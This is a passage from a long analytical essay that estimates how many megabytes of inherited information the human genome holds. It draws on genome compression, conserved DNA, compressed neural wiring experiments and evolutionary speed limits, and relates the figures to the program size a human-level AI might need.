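The step with the public list works because people share most of their variants. Christley and colleagues took about 9 million known single-letter variants from the dbSNP database, put them in a fixed order, and wrote a 1 for each variant Watson had and a 0 for each he didn't. The resulting list takes up 1.13 MB and covers 2.72 million of his 3.3 million single-letter changes, at about 3.3 bits each. The program stores the remaining 0.6 million as before.

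The receiver can restore the genome only with the same reference and the same list of variants, which the *DNAzip* project page at UC Irvine offers as downloads of 840 MB and 140 MB. Someone who had neither would need about 984 MB in total, including the 4 MB attachment, which is more than Watson's whole genome takes at 2 bits per base. Yao, Hu and colleagues (2022) say in *SparkGC* that the inputs DNAZip requires limit its practical use, and Yanovsky points out that a reference stored separately can be inconvenient to find again after long storage.

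A team at Stanford later compressed Watson's genome further, to 2.5 MB, again using a known genome as the reference, according to Stanford Engineering's *making personalized medicine practical*. Wandelt and Leser compressed 1,000 human genomes by a factor of 397, to roughly 8 MB each, using a reference but no list of variants.

The smallest figures per person come from compressing many people's genomes together. Deorowicz, Danek and Niemiec (2015), in *GDC 2*, stored both copies of the genomes of 1,092 people in about 700 MB, or 0.64 MB per person. As plain text, the same genomes take 6,670,000 MB. The program first rewrites each genome as instructions to copy a given number of letters from a given position in the reference genome, with single letters wherever nothing matches. It then looks for runs of the same instructions in the genomes it has already processed. Even very distant relatives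 inherit some of the same blocks of variants, so a run that describes part of one person's chromosome often describes part of someone else's. Deorowicz and Grabowski report a lower figure, 0.395 MB per person, for a program that started from ready-made lists of each person's variants.

These people's genomes were sequenced by comparison with a reference, which probably makes them look more alike than they are. Deorowicz and colleagues also tried eleven human genomes from separate assemblies, and the best program compressed them only 194-fold, to about 16 MB each. Separately assembled genomes usually differ more for technical reasons, and a collection of eleven has fewer shared blocks than one of a thousand. So the real difference between two people is probably between 0.3 MB per copy and 16 MB.

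### Why a person is not 4 MB

Four megabytes is an estimate of K(x|R), where x is Watson's genome and R is the reference, and not of K(x). The two are related by

K(x) ≤ K(R) + K(x|R) + c.

With 539 MB for the reference and about 8 MB for the differences, the right-hand side is about 547 MB. (Using the smaller figure for the differences would mean adding the list of variants as well.) For a whole collection of people the rule is the same:

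K(R, x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ K(R) + K(x₁|R) + K(x₂|R, x₁) + … + overhead.

Each new person's genome adds only the information that the reference and the earlier genomes don't already supply. Deorowicz and colleagues didn't count the reference in their 700 MB for the GDC 2 collection, so the total is about 539 + 700 = 1,239 MB, or 1.13 MB per person. If each of a million people added 0.64 MB, the average would be just over 0.64 MB, since the reference would add only about 540 bytes per person. But it would still take well over 500 MB of information to produce the first person's genome.

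Given one identical twin's genome, the other's can be described in perhaps a few hundred bytes, as a short list of new mutations, but those bytes alone are not enough to build a human being. The 4 MB figure likewise covers only a genome's differences from a reference. It is useful for planning a hospital's data storage and for showing how much inherited information separates one person from another. It does not measure the information needed to make a person, so any comparison with the size of a program should add the reference genome first.

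### How much of the sequence matters

The similarity between people does bear on the minimum size in another way. Szewczyk and Rahmann cite an estimate that a typical person differs from the reference by about 20 million base pairs, or 0.6 per cent of the genome. At 2 bits each, that is 5 MB, close to what DNAZip needed. (Estimates that people are 99.9 per cent identical are about right if only single-letter changes count.) Some of these differences cause disease or make it more likely, but most do no noticeable harm, so a design for a person could use any of the common versions at those places. In Fortnow's split between structure and randomness, the few megabytes that distinguish Watson from the reference are mostly randomness, and a designer who would accept any healthy person can leave that part out.

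Leaving out those few megabytes would save only about 1 per cent, but a designer might be able to leave out more, because agreement between people is weak evidence that a letter is necessary. All living people inherited their DNA from shared ancestors who lived fairly recently, and most letters haven't had time to change since then, whether they matter or not. Even a letter in a dead transposon may therefore be the same in nearly everyone.

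Biologists get a better estimate by comparing distantly related species, such as humans and mice, whose ancestors separated 70 to 90 million years ago. Mutations have since piled up in both lines where a letter makes no difference. The two species still tend to have the same letter where it matters, because individuals with a harmful change have left fewer descendants. By this test, natural selection has conserved about 10 per cent of the human genome.

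Researchers can now run a similar test within our own species, using very large samples of people. Where mutations are harmful, they turn up less often than expected from the mutation rate. These comparisons also suggest that selection protects only about 10 per cent of the genome.

Other biologists count DNA as functional if it takes part in some biochemical activity, such as when a cell copies it into RNA or a protein attaches to it. These estimates range up to 80 per cent. The table converts the main estimates into megabytes, at 2 bits per base and a total of 764 MB.

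| What counts as functional | Share of the genome | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Biochemical activity | up to 80% | 611 MB |
| Control of genes, on a high estimate | 20% | 153 MB |
| Conservation by natural selection | about 10% | 76 MB |
| Code for proteins | 1–2% | 8–15 MB |

Conservation is the better test for estimating minimum size because a designer needs to know whether a change would do any harm, and conservation comes close to measuring that. A protein may attach to a stretch of DNA without affecting the person, and many biologists think that much of the RNA in cells does nothing, but the biochemical estimate would count all of this. Comparisons with mice miss DNA that became useful only recently in the human line, which might include some of what makes human brains different. However, comparisons among living people also give about 10 per cent, so the missing part is probably not large.

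Even in DNA that matters, a letter can carry fewer than 2 useful bits. The cell reads protein-coding DNA in groups of three letters. There are 64 possible groups but only 21 meanings: 20 amino acids (the units of proteins) and an instruction to stop. Choosing among 21 meanings takes at most 4.4 bits, while three letters take 6. By that count, the 8–15 MB of protein-coding DNA shrinks to about 6–11 MB. A stretch of DNA that only keeps two other stretches a certain distance apart needs almost no information beyond its length.

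The conserved 10 per cent of the genome probably compresses less well than the rest, because JARVIS3 saves space mainly on repeats, and most repeats are old transposons that selection doesn't protect. Its compressed size is therefore probably more than 54 MB, which is 10 per cent of the whole compressed genome.

The best estimate of how much of the human genome selection maintains is about 76 MB, which includes everything needed to build the liver and the skin. Unlike the 539 MB, this figure isn't an upper bound on inherited information, because nobody has grown a person from a genome with the other 90 per cent deleted. That DNA might matter in bulk even if no single letter in it does. The proven upper bound, given the egg, the womb and a childhood, therefore remains near 550 MB.

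## How much of the genome specifies a brain that can learn

Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, so the part that a learning machine has to match is smaller than 550 MB. Several writers have estimated that part and treated the answer as the size of a program. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The genome is the main description of a person that a newborn inherits.
2. It holds at most about 550 MB of information, and natural selection probably maintains only about 76 MB of it.
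3. Only some of that concerns the brain.
4. A brain that grows from this description, with an ordinary upbringing, learns to do a person's intellectual work.
5. The egg, the womb and the chemistry of the cell add little that is specific to intelligence.
6. A programmer could write down what the genome contributes in about as many bits, as a program that runs fast enough to use.

If all of this is true, a program of that size is enough for a human-level machine, provided it gets experience comparable to a child's.

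The size of the genome is well established, and so is people's ability to learn. The brain's share of the genome is uncertain, but overestimating it only makes an upper bound looser. Most of the uncertainty is about what the egg and the cell's chemistry add, and whether computer code could do the same job in a similar number of bits.

### Estimates of the inherited description

The simplest estimate counts the whole genome at 2 bits per base. Yudkowsky has used a figure of 750 MB, while stressing that most of the genome is junk.

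The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a much lower estimate in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, where he wrote that the genome's 800 million bytes contain only 23 million bytes of useful information once redundancy is removed. His example was Alu, a short sequence that occurs hundreds of thousands of times. By 2010 his figure had risen to 50 million bytes. He assigned about half of that to the brain and converted the resulting 25 million bytes into a million lines of code, according to Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, which reprints a biologist's attack on the claim.

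Kurzweil described the 50 million bytes as the result of lossless compression, in a passage quoted in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). That can't be right, because the best compressors still need 539 MB for the genome. Alu makes up about 11 per cent of human DNA by Smith's figures, so even deleting every copy would save only about 84 MB. But 50 million bytes is a reasonable rough estimate of the DNA that matters, since it isn't far below the 76 MB that selection appears to maintain. Assigning half of it to the brain looks like a guess, because many genes work both in the brain and elsewhere and can't be cleanly divided.

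The conversion to lines of code uses 25 bytes per line, which is plausible for uncompressed code. But code is repetitive, and an ordinary compressor shrinks it several-fold, so if 25 million bytes is the compressed size, the full program would be several million lines long.

Smith looked for the stage between DNA and a thinking adult that takes the least information to describe. If everything the genome contributes has to pass through that stage, the information needed to describe it limits the contribution. DNA gives rise to RNA and then to proteins, and the interactions between proteins and other chemicals direct how cells grow and connect. Smith decided that the stage he was looking for was the proteome, by which he meant the whole network of chemical interactions in a cell.

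He described this network as a set of equations, one for how fast each chemical's concentration changes. The smaller of his two versions has 23,000 proteins and 10,000 other chemicals. He assumed that each chemical directly depends on two others on average. Picking two out of 33,000 takes about 29 bits, the strengths of the effects take 48, and the starting concentration takes 5. That makes 82 bits per chemical, or 2.7 million bits (about 0.3 MB) in all. (He gives 2.4 million, apparently because he used natural rather than base-two logarithms for the first item.) The larger version also counts the pieces of RNA that cells assemble into messenger RNA, and he estimates that it takes 32 million bits (about 4 MB). He thinks each total could be wrong by a factor of three.

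These totals depend heavily on the assumption of two influences per chemical. With ten, the same method gives about 9 million bits for the smaller version. The equations also track only concentrations, but the growth of a nerve fibre depends on where in the cell each chemical is. The totals are therefore a guess at how compact a description of human chemistry could be. They aren't a strict upper bound, because nobody has grown a simulated person from such equations.

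Computer scientist Eric Baum reached a similar total using a different method, which Smith reports with updated numbers. An average protein is a chain of 300 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, so it takes 1,297 bits to specify. About 23,000 proteins therefore take 30 million bits, which Baum's method doubles to 60 million to account for the control of genes. But many different chains can do the same job. In one experiment, about one in 10¹¹ random chains of 80 amino acids could bind to ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. If all possible chains were numbered in a fixed random order, the first one that worked would typically have a number around 10¹¹, which takes 37 bits to write. Using 37 bits per protein instead of 1,297 reduces the doubled total to 1.7 million bits, or about 0.2 MB.

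This applies functional compression to proteins. The estimate relies on a single experiment, as Smith admits, and binding to ATP is easy compared with what many proteins do. Harder tasks would add relatively few bits, though, because the number of bits grows with the logarithm of how rare a working chain is. A job that only one chain in 10²² can do still takes just 73 bits.

The smallest estimate comes from Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI. He thinks a single learning algorithm runs throughout the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. A programmer who already had the algorithm would mainly need a table of which regions connect to which, plus settings for each region, such as when it should stop learning. Byrnes guessed, with very low confidence, that this would take a few kilobytes. That size is plausible, since a table with a yes-or-no entry for every pair of 200 regions takes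 40,000 bits, or 5 KB. But his guess excludes the learning algorithm and everything outside the cortex, including whatever makes a baby pay attention to speech.

Ajeya Cotra, who has forecast AI progress by comparison with biology, used the genome differently. Her "genome anchor" is the hypothesis that a transformative AI model has about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10⁸, which would take up 1,500 MB at 16 bits each. She compares training to evolution, so it makes some sense to compare the parameters to the genome. But her figure is for the size of a trained network, while the other figures are closer to the size of source code. The largest current models have more than a thousand times as many parameters.

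| Estimate | Size | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 750 MB | The whole genome, uncompressed |
| Kurzweil, earlier | 23 MB | The genome without its redundancy |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 25 MB | The brain's half of 50 MB |
| Smith, whole person | 0.3 or 4 MB | The chemical network of a human cell |
| Baum, as corrected by Smith | 0.2 MB | Proteins chosen by function, and their control |
| Smith, intelligence only | 6 or 81 KB | 2 per cent of the chemical network |
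| Byrnes | A few KB | Connections and settings of the cortex |
| Cotra | 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters | A trained network |

### Smith's 2 per cent

Smith's estimates of 6 and 81 KB are 2 per cent of his totals for a whole person. He wanted only the part of the description that makes humans, unlike other animals, intelligent, and he took the percentage from the common statement that human and chimpanzee genomes are 98 per cent similar.

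The result is a conditional complexity. It estimates how much information must be added to a description of a chimpanzee to get a human, just as 4 MB of data turns a reference genome into James Watson's. A chimpanzee's brain can already see, remember and learn by watching others, and a programmer would have to write all of that too. The figure therefore can't be an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of human intelligence, although Smith presents it as one.

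The 2 per cent is doubtful even as a measure of the difference, because it is a proportion of DNA letters and he applies it to a network of interactions between chemicals. His footnote quotes a finding that only 29 per cent of genes code for identical proteins in the two species. If he had used the other 71 per cent, the result would have been about 35 times larger, at 0.2 or 2.9 MB. That is probably too high, because the typical protein has acquired only one change of its own since the species separated, and many such changes may do nothing. Neither percentage measures how many interactions differ. A thousand changed letters might have no effect, while one in a gene that controls other genes might affect the growth of the whole cortex.

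Smith's figure for a whole person, which already includes the brain, is therefore the better one to use. With his margin of error, it ranges from about 0.1 to 12 MB.

### Why the genome must contain wiring rules

All of these estimates are tiny compared with the number of bits needed to list the brain's connections, which Zador (2019) calculated in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and about 10¹⁴ connections between them, called synapses. Specifying which neuron a connection targets takes 37 bits, so the complete list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 million MB. That is about 600,000 times the size of the uncompressed genome, and it doesn't include the strength of each connection.

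The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, is large enough to list every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table with a yes or no for every pair has about 91,000 entries. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the worm's genome holds about 200 million bits, so the table would take up less than a thousandth of it. The wiring is in fact largely the same from one worm to the next.

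The human genome can't contain a list of the brain's connections, so it must encode rules for making them. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Other rules depend on the molecules on a cell's surface, which a growing nerve fibre uses to find its target. The cortex may also repeat one basic circuit many times. Zador gives a more interesting rule: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible. This rule is short, but following it takes an enormous amount of computation.

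The rules must specify more than an ability to learn, because many animals do complicated things with little or no practice. *Complex computation from developmental priors* mentions that newly hatched turtles head out to sea. Zador describes two species of deer mice that dig burrows of different shapes. When mothers of one species raise pups of the other, the pups still dig burrows shaped like those of their biological parents.

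Rules also leave some connections to chance. If two neurons of the right types connect with a probability of one in ten, the connections in one brain take a great many bits to describe, but nearly all of those bits record chance outcomes. A designer doesn't need them, just as a machine that imitates a biased coin doesn't need a record of the coin's tosses.

### Experiments with compressed wiring

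Shuvaev and colleagues, who work in Zador's laboratory, tested how far rules can shrink the wiring of an artificial network. They used a small network to stand in for the genome and a large one to stand in for the brain. The procedure was:

1. Give each neuron in the large network a binary label. The labels had ten digits in the simplest experiment.
2. Train the large network briefly on its task.
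3. Train the small network to take the labels of two neurons and return the strength of the connection between them.
4. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's answers, and repeat from the second step.

After 500 rounds in the simplest experiment, they tested the large network with the weights the small one had generated, before any further training. The table shows the results for recognising images. Guessing would score 10 per cent.

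| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score before further training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs of ten kinds of thing | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

At 322-fold compression, the description of the digit recogniser has 1,973 numbers, or about 8 KB at 32 bits each. Shuffling the weights reduced the score to chance, so their pattern matters as well as their general spread. A network that plays the video game *BeamRider* did almost as well as the original after about 3,500-fold compression. A network that makes a simulated cheetah run performed close to a fully trained one at 4.9-fold compression and modestly worse beyond that.

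These ratios are far below 600,000. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the method should do better on larger networks, because the labels lengthen slowly as the network grows. Labels of 37 digits are enough for 10¹¹ neurons, and the smallest possible generating network grows in proportion to the label's length. The experiments are too small to show whether such a small network could generate a *useful* brain. The ratios also leave out the layout of the large network, including the arrangement that lets a photograph recogniser look for the same feature everywhere in the picture.

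The experiments also measure inborn skill more than the ability to learn. In the photograph task, the compressed network started well ahead but improved along the same curve as a network with random starting weights. Weights generated from rules for digits slowed learning on pictures of clothing, but rules for photographs helped a network learn house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did, cutting training from about twenty passes through the data to one. So a short description can hold knowledge useful for a related task. But the researchers supplied the learning algorithm themselves and did not try to compress it, whereas the human genome, according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), contains both innate knowledge and the learning mechanisms people use throughout life.

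Lachi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, used less exact rules. They sorted neurons into types and stored only two numbers for each pair of types, the average strength of a connection and how much it varies. They gave each connection a random strength with that average and spread. In image recognition, this method did worse than exact rules at low compression but better at high compression. In simulated walking and running, the score declined gradually as they reduced the number of types, then dropped quickly at around 16 types. Even with no compression, the random method reached about 75 per cent of an ordinary network's score on one simulated body and 45 per cent on another.

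With 16 types on each side, describing the connections between two layers takes 512 numbers, however many neurons there are. If a human brain had 1,000 types of neuron, a table covering every pair of types would have a million entries and take up 2 MB at two bytes per entry. The real rules must also specify where each type grows and how its connections change with use, but the example shows that a few megabytes of rules can determine a lot about 10¹⁴ connections.

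Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) compare compressed wiring directly with ordinary training in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. They built a network from copies of one module of 20 to 80 neurons, and added a copy each time the task became harder. In one task, the network reads a stream of 0s and 1s and must report whether the last *n* digits add up to an odd or an even number, for every *n* from 2 up to a limit N. In the other, it must compare the latest digit with earlier ones.

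All the modules have the same internal wiring, but the links from each module to the next can differ. With modules of 80 neurons and N = 40, there are 38 sets of links with 6,400 weights each, or 243,200 weights. Ordinary training had to set each weight individually. In the other version, a small network generated each weight from the positions of the two neurons it connects and the number of the module. Going by the sizes Hamidi and colleagues give, this network needs only a few thousand numbers, and that total hardly grows when the task gets harder. Both versions solved the tasks up to N = 40. In modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the generated links also withstood random disturbance better.

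The links from ordinary training looked much more complicated. Their patterns were almost unrelated from one module to the next, with average correlations of 0.05 to 0.14, compared with 0.67 to 0.90 for the generated links. Ordinary training found a complicated solution even though a simple one did the same job, which supports the earlier point that a particular set of weights can be more complex than the task requires. However, the tasks suit a repeated rule unusually well, and the researchers still trained the output connections in the ordinary way.

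### Objections to reading the genome as a program size

The best-known dispute began when the biologist PZ Myers attacked Kurzweil's estimate in 2010. In a post that Gizmodo reprinted, he called the genome "a collection of molecular tools wrapped up in bits of conditional logic". He argued that the brain's design isn't in the genome, because the brain emerges from countless interactions between cells, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of these. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) added that the genome is like a seed that starts a process, and that later interactions add more and more information.

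Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain's design from DNA. He had used the genome as one of several arguments against the idea that a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. Skepticblog accepted this clarification but still rejected his claim that the genome limits the information in a brain before it has any experience.

Myers is right that nobody can read the brain's design off the genome, but any information beyond the genome must have a source. An interaction between two cells depends on their genes, their chemistry, their surroundings and chance. Chance adds only accidents that a designer can leave out. The egg's molecular machinery is essential, but the same genome encodes most of it, since a daughter inherits the genes she will need to make eggs. The egg's mitochondria, which supply energy, have their own DNA, but it would fit in about 4 KB.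 In Smith's smaller model, the starting concentrations of all the chemicals add about 20 KB. The womb provides food, oxygen and hormones, but it seems unlikely to pass on much detail about wiring. Myers's objection therefore raises the estimate, but the increase is probably small compared with 76 MB.

The laws of chemistry may also be short to write down, but a program that grew a brain by simulating every molecule would be too slow to use. A usable program would need shortcuts, and nobody knows how long a description of those would be. Myers's point about how little biologists understand does matter here, because they can't yet say which parts of development a programmer could skip.

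In a computer game that generates its own landscapes, a seed of a few digits can produce an enormous world. There is a counting argument against the related objection that a small genome might likewise produce a brain with far more design in it than the genome contains. Suppose a player wants a particular building at a particular spot, and only one world in 2¹⁰⁰ has it. The player will have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ seeds, and the seed that works will typically be about 100 bits long. The generator makes the world bigger and more varied, but no more likely to match what the player wants.

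The same reasoning applies to a brain. In hungry animals, a connection between two small groups of neurons reduces the energy spent on keeping warm. The chemistry of proteins doesn't make this connection more likely than the many similar ones that would be useless or harmful, so some part of the genome has to specify it. If one in a thousand random wirings would include a given useful connection, specifying that connection takes about 10 bits, and specifying a thousand independent ones takes about 10,000. *The Genomic Code* (2024) describes the genome as a generative model of the organism, which is compatible with the counting argument because a generative model also has to store whatever is particular to what it generates.

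The counting argument has two exceptions. A process that searches for designs that meet a simple goal can produce an elaborate one from a short description, as AlphaZero did with Go. And a brain that learns takes in information from the world. Both allow an adult brain to be far more complex than the genome without requiring a longer inherited description. The comparison with game worlds therefore doesn't change the estimate, and is mainly a reminder that the estimate doesn't cover the finished brain.

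A child who never heard a language would not learn to speak, however good the genome, so the estimate describes a machine that still needs an upbringing and a culture to learn from. Children also learn by acting and from how adults respond, so a machine that has only text may need a different learning system and possibly a longer program.

The most serious objection to the genome argument is that DNA and computer code are different languages, and we don't know how long a translator between them would have to be. Its defenders reply that an idea that takes twelve seconds to say in English probably takes about as long in Swahili, so the natural first guess is that a specification would be about as long in code as in DNA. But English and Swahili both come from human brains and serve similar purposes, so they have much more in common than cells and computers do.

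Some things are clearly shorter in code. A program can multiply two long numbers in about one line, while evolution has produced very few brains that can do it quickly. A rule for strengthening a connection might take dozens of proteins in a cell but only one line of arithmetic in a program. Other things may be shorter in DNA, because chemistry does part of the work. A nerve fibre can grow towards the source of a chemical that spreads through the tissue, while a program has to represent both the tissue and the spreading. A machine doesn't need to grow from a single cell, so it can probably do without much of this. The code for the learning system would therefore more likely than not be shorter than 76 MB. But this is a judgement about engineering, and the objection still means that the number could be too high or too low.

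A size estimate also doesn't predict how soon anyone will write the program. There are 2 to the power of 200 million possible files of 25 MB, and knowing that one of them would work doesn't help much in finding it.

### Species with larger genomes

Larger genomes don't produce more intelligent animals, even if the genome limits how much design a brain can have. The table gives genome sizes at 2 bits per base, using Smith's 2006 list for every species except humans.

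| Species | Genome | Genes |
|---|---|---|
| Whisk fern | 62,500 MB | not given |
| Lungfish | 25,000 MB | not given |
| Human | 764 MB | 23,000 |
| Mouse | 750 MB | 27,000 |
| Chicken | 263 MB | 19,000 |
| Pufferfish | 98 MB | 23,000 |
| Honeybee | 56 MB | 14,000 |
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 25 MB | 20,000 |

A lungfish has over 30 times as much DNA as a person by these figures, and more than 40 times as much by Zador's. The whisk fern also has more DNA than a person, and it has no brain. The number of genes is no better a guide, since a worm with 302 neurons has almost as many as a human. These cases show that total genome size doesn't determine intelligence, but they don't refute the upper bound, because a genome can contain any amount of material that does nothing for the brain.

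Because the lungfish shows that the human genome could have been much larger, Zador also suggests that our genome's limited size may be an advantage, since it forces evolution to find general wiring rules instead of storing particular solutions. But if only about a tenth of our DNA is functional, total size isn't the constraint, and adding more dead transposons wouldn't have let evolution store a more detailed brain. His suggestion might still hold for the functional part, if something else keeps that part small.

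A larger brain also doesn't need a proportionally larger description. One more round of division doubles the number of cells that produce neurons, and a small change in timing may be enough to specify it. If the same wiring rules still work at the new size, the brain gains an enormous number of connections with almost no extra information.

The smaller genomes in the table also give upper bounds on how much DNA it takes to specify a brain that can learn. A honeybee learns the way to flowers and back with 56 MB of DNA, and a pufferfish has a complete vertebrate body and a brain that learns with 98 MB, about an eighth of the human total. Neither animal has human-level intelligence, so these bounds don't apply to a human-level machine, but they make it unlikely that most of the human 550 MB is there to support learning.

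## How much information natural selection could have added

The amount of DNA a species carries limits its inherited information, and the time it has had to evolve may limit it too. Copying errors alone produce random letters, and only natural selection makes useful letters more likely than chance would. If selection can add only so many bits in each generation, the number of generations since two species separated limits how much their designs can differ.

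### One site in the genome

Suppose A, C, G and T are equally common at one position, or site, in a population's DNA, and individuals with G leave slightly more surviving offspring. G becomes more common until everyone has it. Selection has then added 2 bits of information at that site, because it has narrowed four equally likely letters to one.

Everyone could also end up with G by luck. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, allow for this by comparing what happens with and without selection:

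D = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ),

where ψ is the probability of each outcome with selection and φ is its probability without. If evolution ran many times from the same start, chance alone would settle on G in a quarter of the runs. Selection strong enough to raise this to 97 per cent, with 1 per cent for each other letter, adds 1.76 bits. Selection that raises it only to 28 per cent adds about 0.003 bits.

Mutation gradually removes this information. In mammals, copying changes a given DNA letter about once in 10⁸ generations. If having G at a site no longer affected fitness, the site would eventually become as likely to hold any other letter as G. To preserve the G, selection has to keep removing copying errors.

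### The one-bit limit

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) defined genetic information by how unlikely a genetic make-up is to arise by chance. He found that this information grows in proportion to the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while a better variant replaces an older one.

In a simple case, a fraction p of the population starts with the better variant, and selection adds log₂(1/p) bits by taking it to 100 per cent. The total load over the generations this takes is ln(1/p), so each unit of load yields 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. Kimura estimated the load at 0.199 per generation, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals had accumulated on the order of 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 MB, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian.

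*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a similar limit that Worden first published in 1995. If each couple has N offspring on average, the species gains at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run. Four offspring give 1 bit and sixteen give 3. All traits under selection across the species share this total. Worden counts only information that shows in bodies or behaviour. For example, a population that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed gains one bit.

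He expects actual rates to be much lower. His example is a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 per cent. Only about one individual in a trillion would have the whole organ by chance, so it has to evolve in steps. Suppose there are ten steps of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2 per cent. About one individual in 16 has the next step by chance, and its descendants need around 130 generations to become half the population. All ten steps take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

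Worden also applies the limit to brains. He estimates that animals have gone through 100 million generations since brains began to evolve, and supposes that a tenth of a bit per generation went into the nervous system. That gives 10 million bits, or 1.25 MB, for the design of any animal brain. The tenth of a bit is only an illustration, and a full bit per generation would give 12.5 MB.

### Faster rates with sex

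The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999 and repeated it in a 2003 textbook. In his model, as Worden describes it, a genome has G positions that are each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation, and then the less fit half dies. The population gains up to about 1 bit per generation with mutation alone, but on the order of √G bits with recombination, where each child gets a mixture of two parents' genes.

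With G = 10,000, random genomes have about 5,000 good positions, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half of the population averages about 40 more good positions than the whole population, so if the other half die, the average rises by 40 in one generation. The survivors' children inherit new mixtures of genes, which restore most of the variation, so selection can raise the average again. If the population is large enough not to lose good variants by chance, nearly all 10,000 positions are good after roughly 200 generations.

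Worden objects that MacKay never properly defines the information he is counting. The objection is partly right, because a good position isn't the same as a bit. By the measure Hledík and colleagues use, going from 50 to 50.4 per cent good positions adds only about half a bit in total. But when all 10,000 positions are reliably good, the gain by that measure is 10,000 bits, an average of about 50 bits per generation, although only half the individuals die in each generation.

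Worden's main objection is that fitness is more like a product of the effects of genes than a sum, because a chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes. That alone makes no difference to MacKay's model. If every good position multiplies fitness by the same amount, the individuals with the most good positions are still the fittest, and the same half dies.

The objection is much stronger where one wrong detail ruins the design. If a circuit works only when several kinds of nerve cell connect correctly, a single correct connection gives no advantage until the others exist. However, genetic studies have found that many traits depend on a large number of sites in the genome, each with a small effect. MacKay's model is therefore reasonable for adjusting something that already exists, such as the size of a brain region, but much less so for building a new circuit.

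Hledík and colleagues proved a more general bound. The information gained in a generation, averaged over the ways evolution might go, is at most

k × N × C,

where N is the population size and k is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 when selection acts on both parents. C is the average cost of selection, which measures how unequally individuals reproduce. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, C is 1 bit.

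This bound is N times higher than the early ones because selection can influence the choice of both parents for each of the N children in the next generation. But a population comes close to the bound only if selection at each site is weak. At the other extreme, suppose only one individual in 10,000 has a useful variant and nobody else reproduces. The variant takes over in one generation, which adds about 13 bits but requires about 13 bits of selection. Weak selection is far more efficient because variants also spread by chance, and selection only has to shift the odds slightly. Kimura and Worden left chance out of their calculations, which is why their limits were so strict.

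For a population of 10,000 with C = 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could fill a tenth of the human genome with information in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this probably didn't happen, because some of the selection was probably strong and its direction may have changed. One bit per generation is therefore a plausible guess, though not a law, for the usual rate at which selection adds information to complicated new designs.

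*No Speed Limit For Evolution*, a critical essay on Worden's paper, points out that selection among sperm can also change a species' genes, without any animal dying or failing to reproduce.

### Yudkowsky's 25 MB ceiling

Even if selection adds information quickly, it has to protect what is already there. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, tried to calculate how much a mammal's genome could hold:

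1. Each harmful mutation eventually causes about one death. A mild one that kills one carrier in 10,000 simply spreads to about 10,000 carriers first.
2. Every letter that matters therefore needs about the same amount of selection to protect it.
3. Mammals have roughly 1 bit of selection per generation, and each letter mutates at a rate of 10⁻⁸, so selection can protect about 10⁸ letters.
4. At 2 bits each, these letters hold 25 MB.

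Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, and it gave a different result. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who rewrote the program, reported that the amount of information that selection could support rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky added a note asking readers not to cite his calculation.

A summary of the discussion on the online forum LessWrong explains the mistake. Even if one mutation causes one death, that death can remove many mutations. If individuals carry M harmful mutations on average, the less fit half of the population carries about √M more than the fitter half, so its deaths remove many at once. With random mating and perfect selection, a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸ would allow about 10¹⁶ useful letters, far more than the 3 billion in the human genome.

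Hledík and colleagues show that the amount of information selection can maintain depends heavily on how strong the selection is. For sites with two possible letters, strong selection can maintain about 0.69/μ bits per unit of cost, where μ is the mutation rate. With μ = 10⁻⁸, that is 69 million bits, or about 9 MB. Weak selection with recombination can maintain about N/μ bits, where N is the population size. For a population of 10,000, that is 10¹² bits, over 160 times the capacity of the human genome.

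They also simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 sites under weak selection. Each site held 0.088 bits, for a total of 88 bits. That was about 50 times as much information per unit of cost as strong selection would have maintained.

Real genomes would hold less information than these formulas suggest, because neighbouring sites tend to be inherited together and genes interact. Even so, mutation doesn't set a useful upper limit below the size of the genome itself. Yudkowsky's 25 MB figure happens to match Kurzweil's figure for the brain, but isn't evidence for it.

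### Conserved letters that selection never chose

The best measured figure is still the DNA that selection conserves, about 76 MB. But selection can conserve a letter it didn't add. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* demonstrates this with a model in which every letter affects the value of every other. In this model, a random genome of 5 million letters needs only about 17 one-letter improvements to reach a point where no single change helps.

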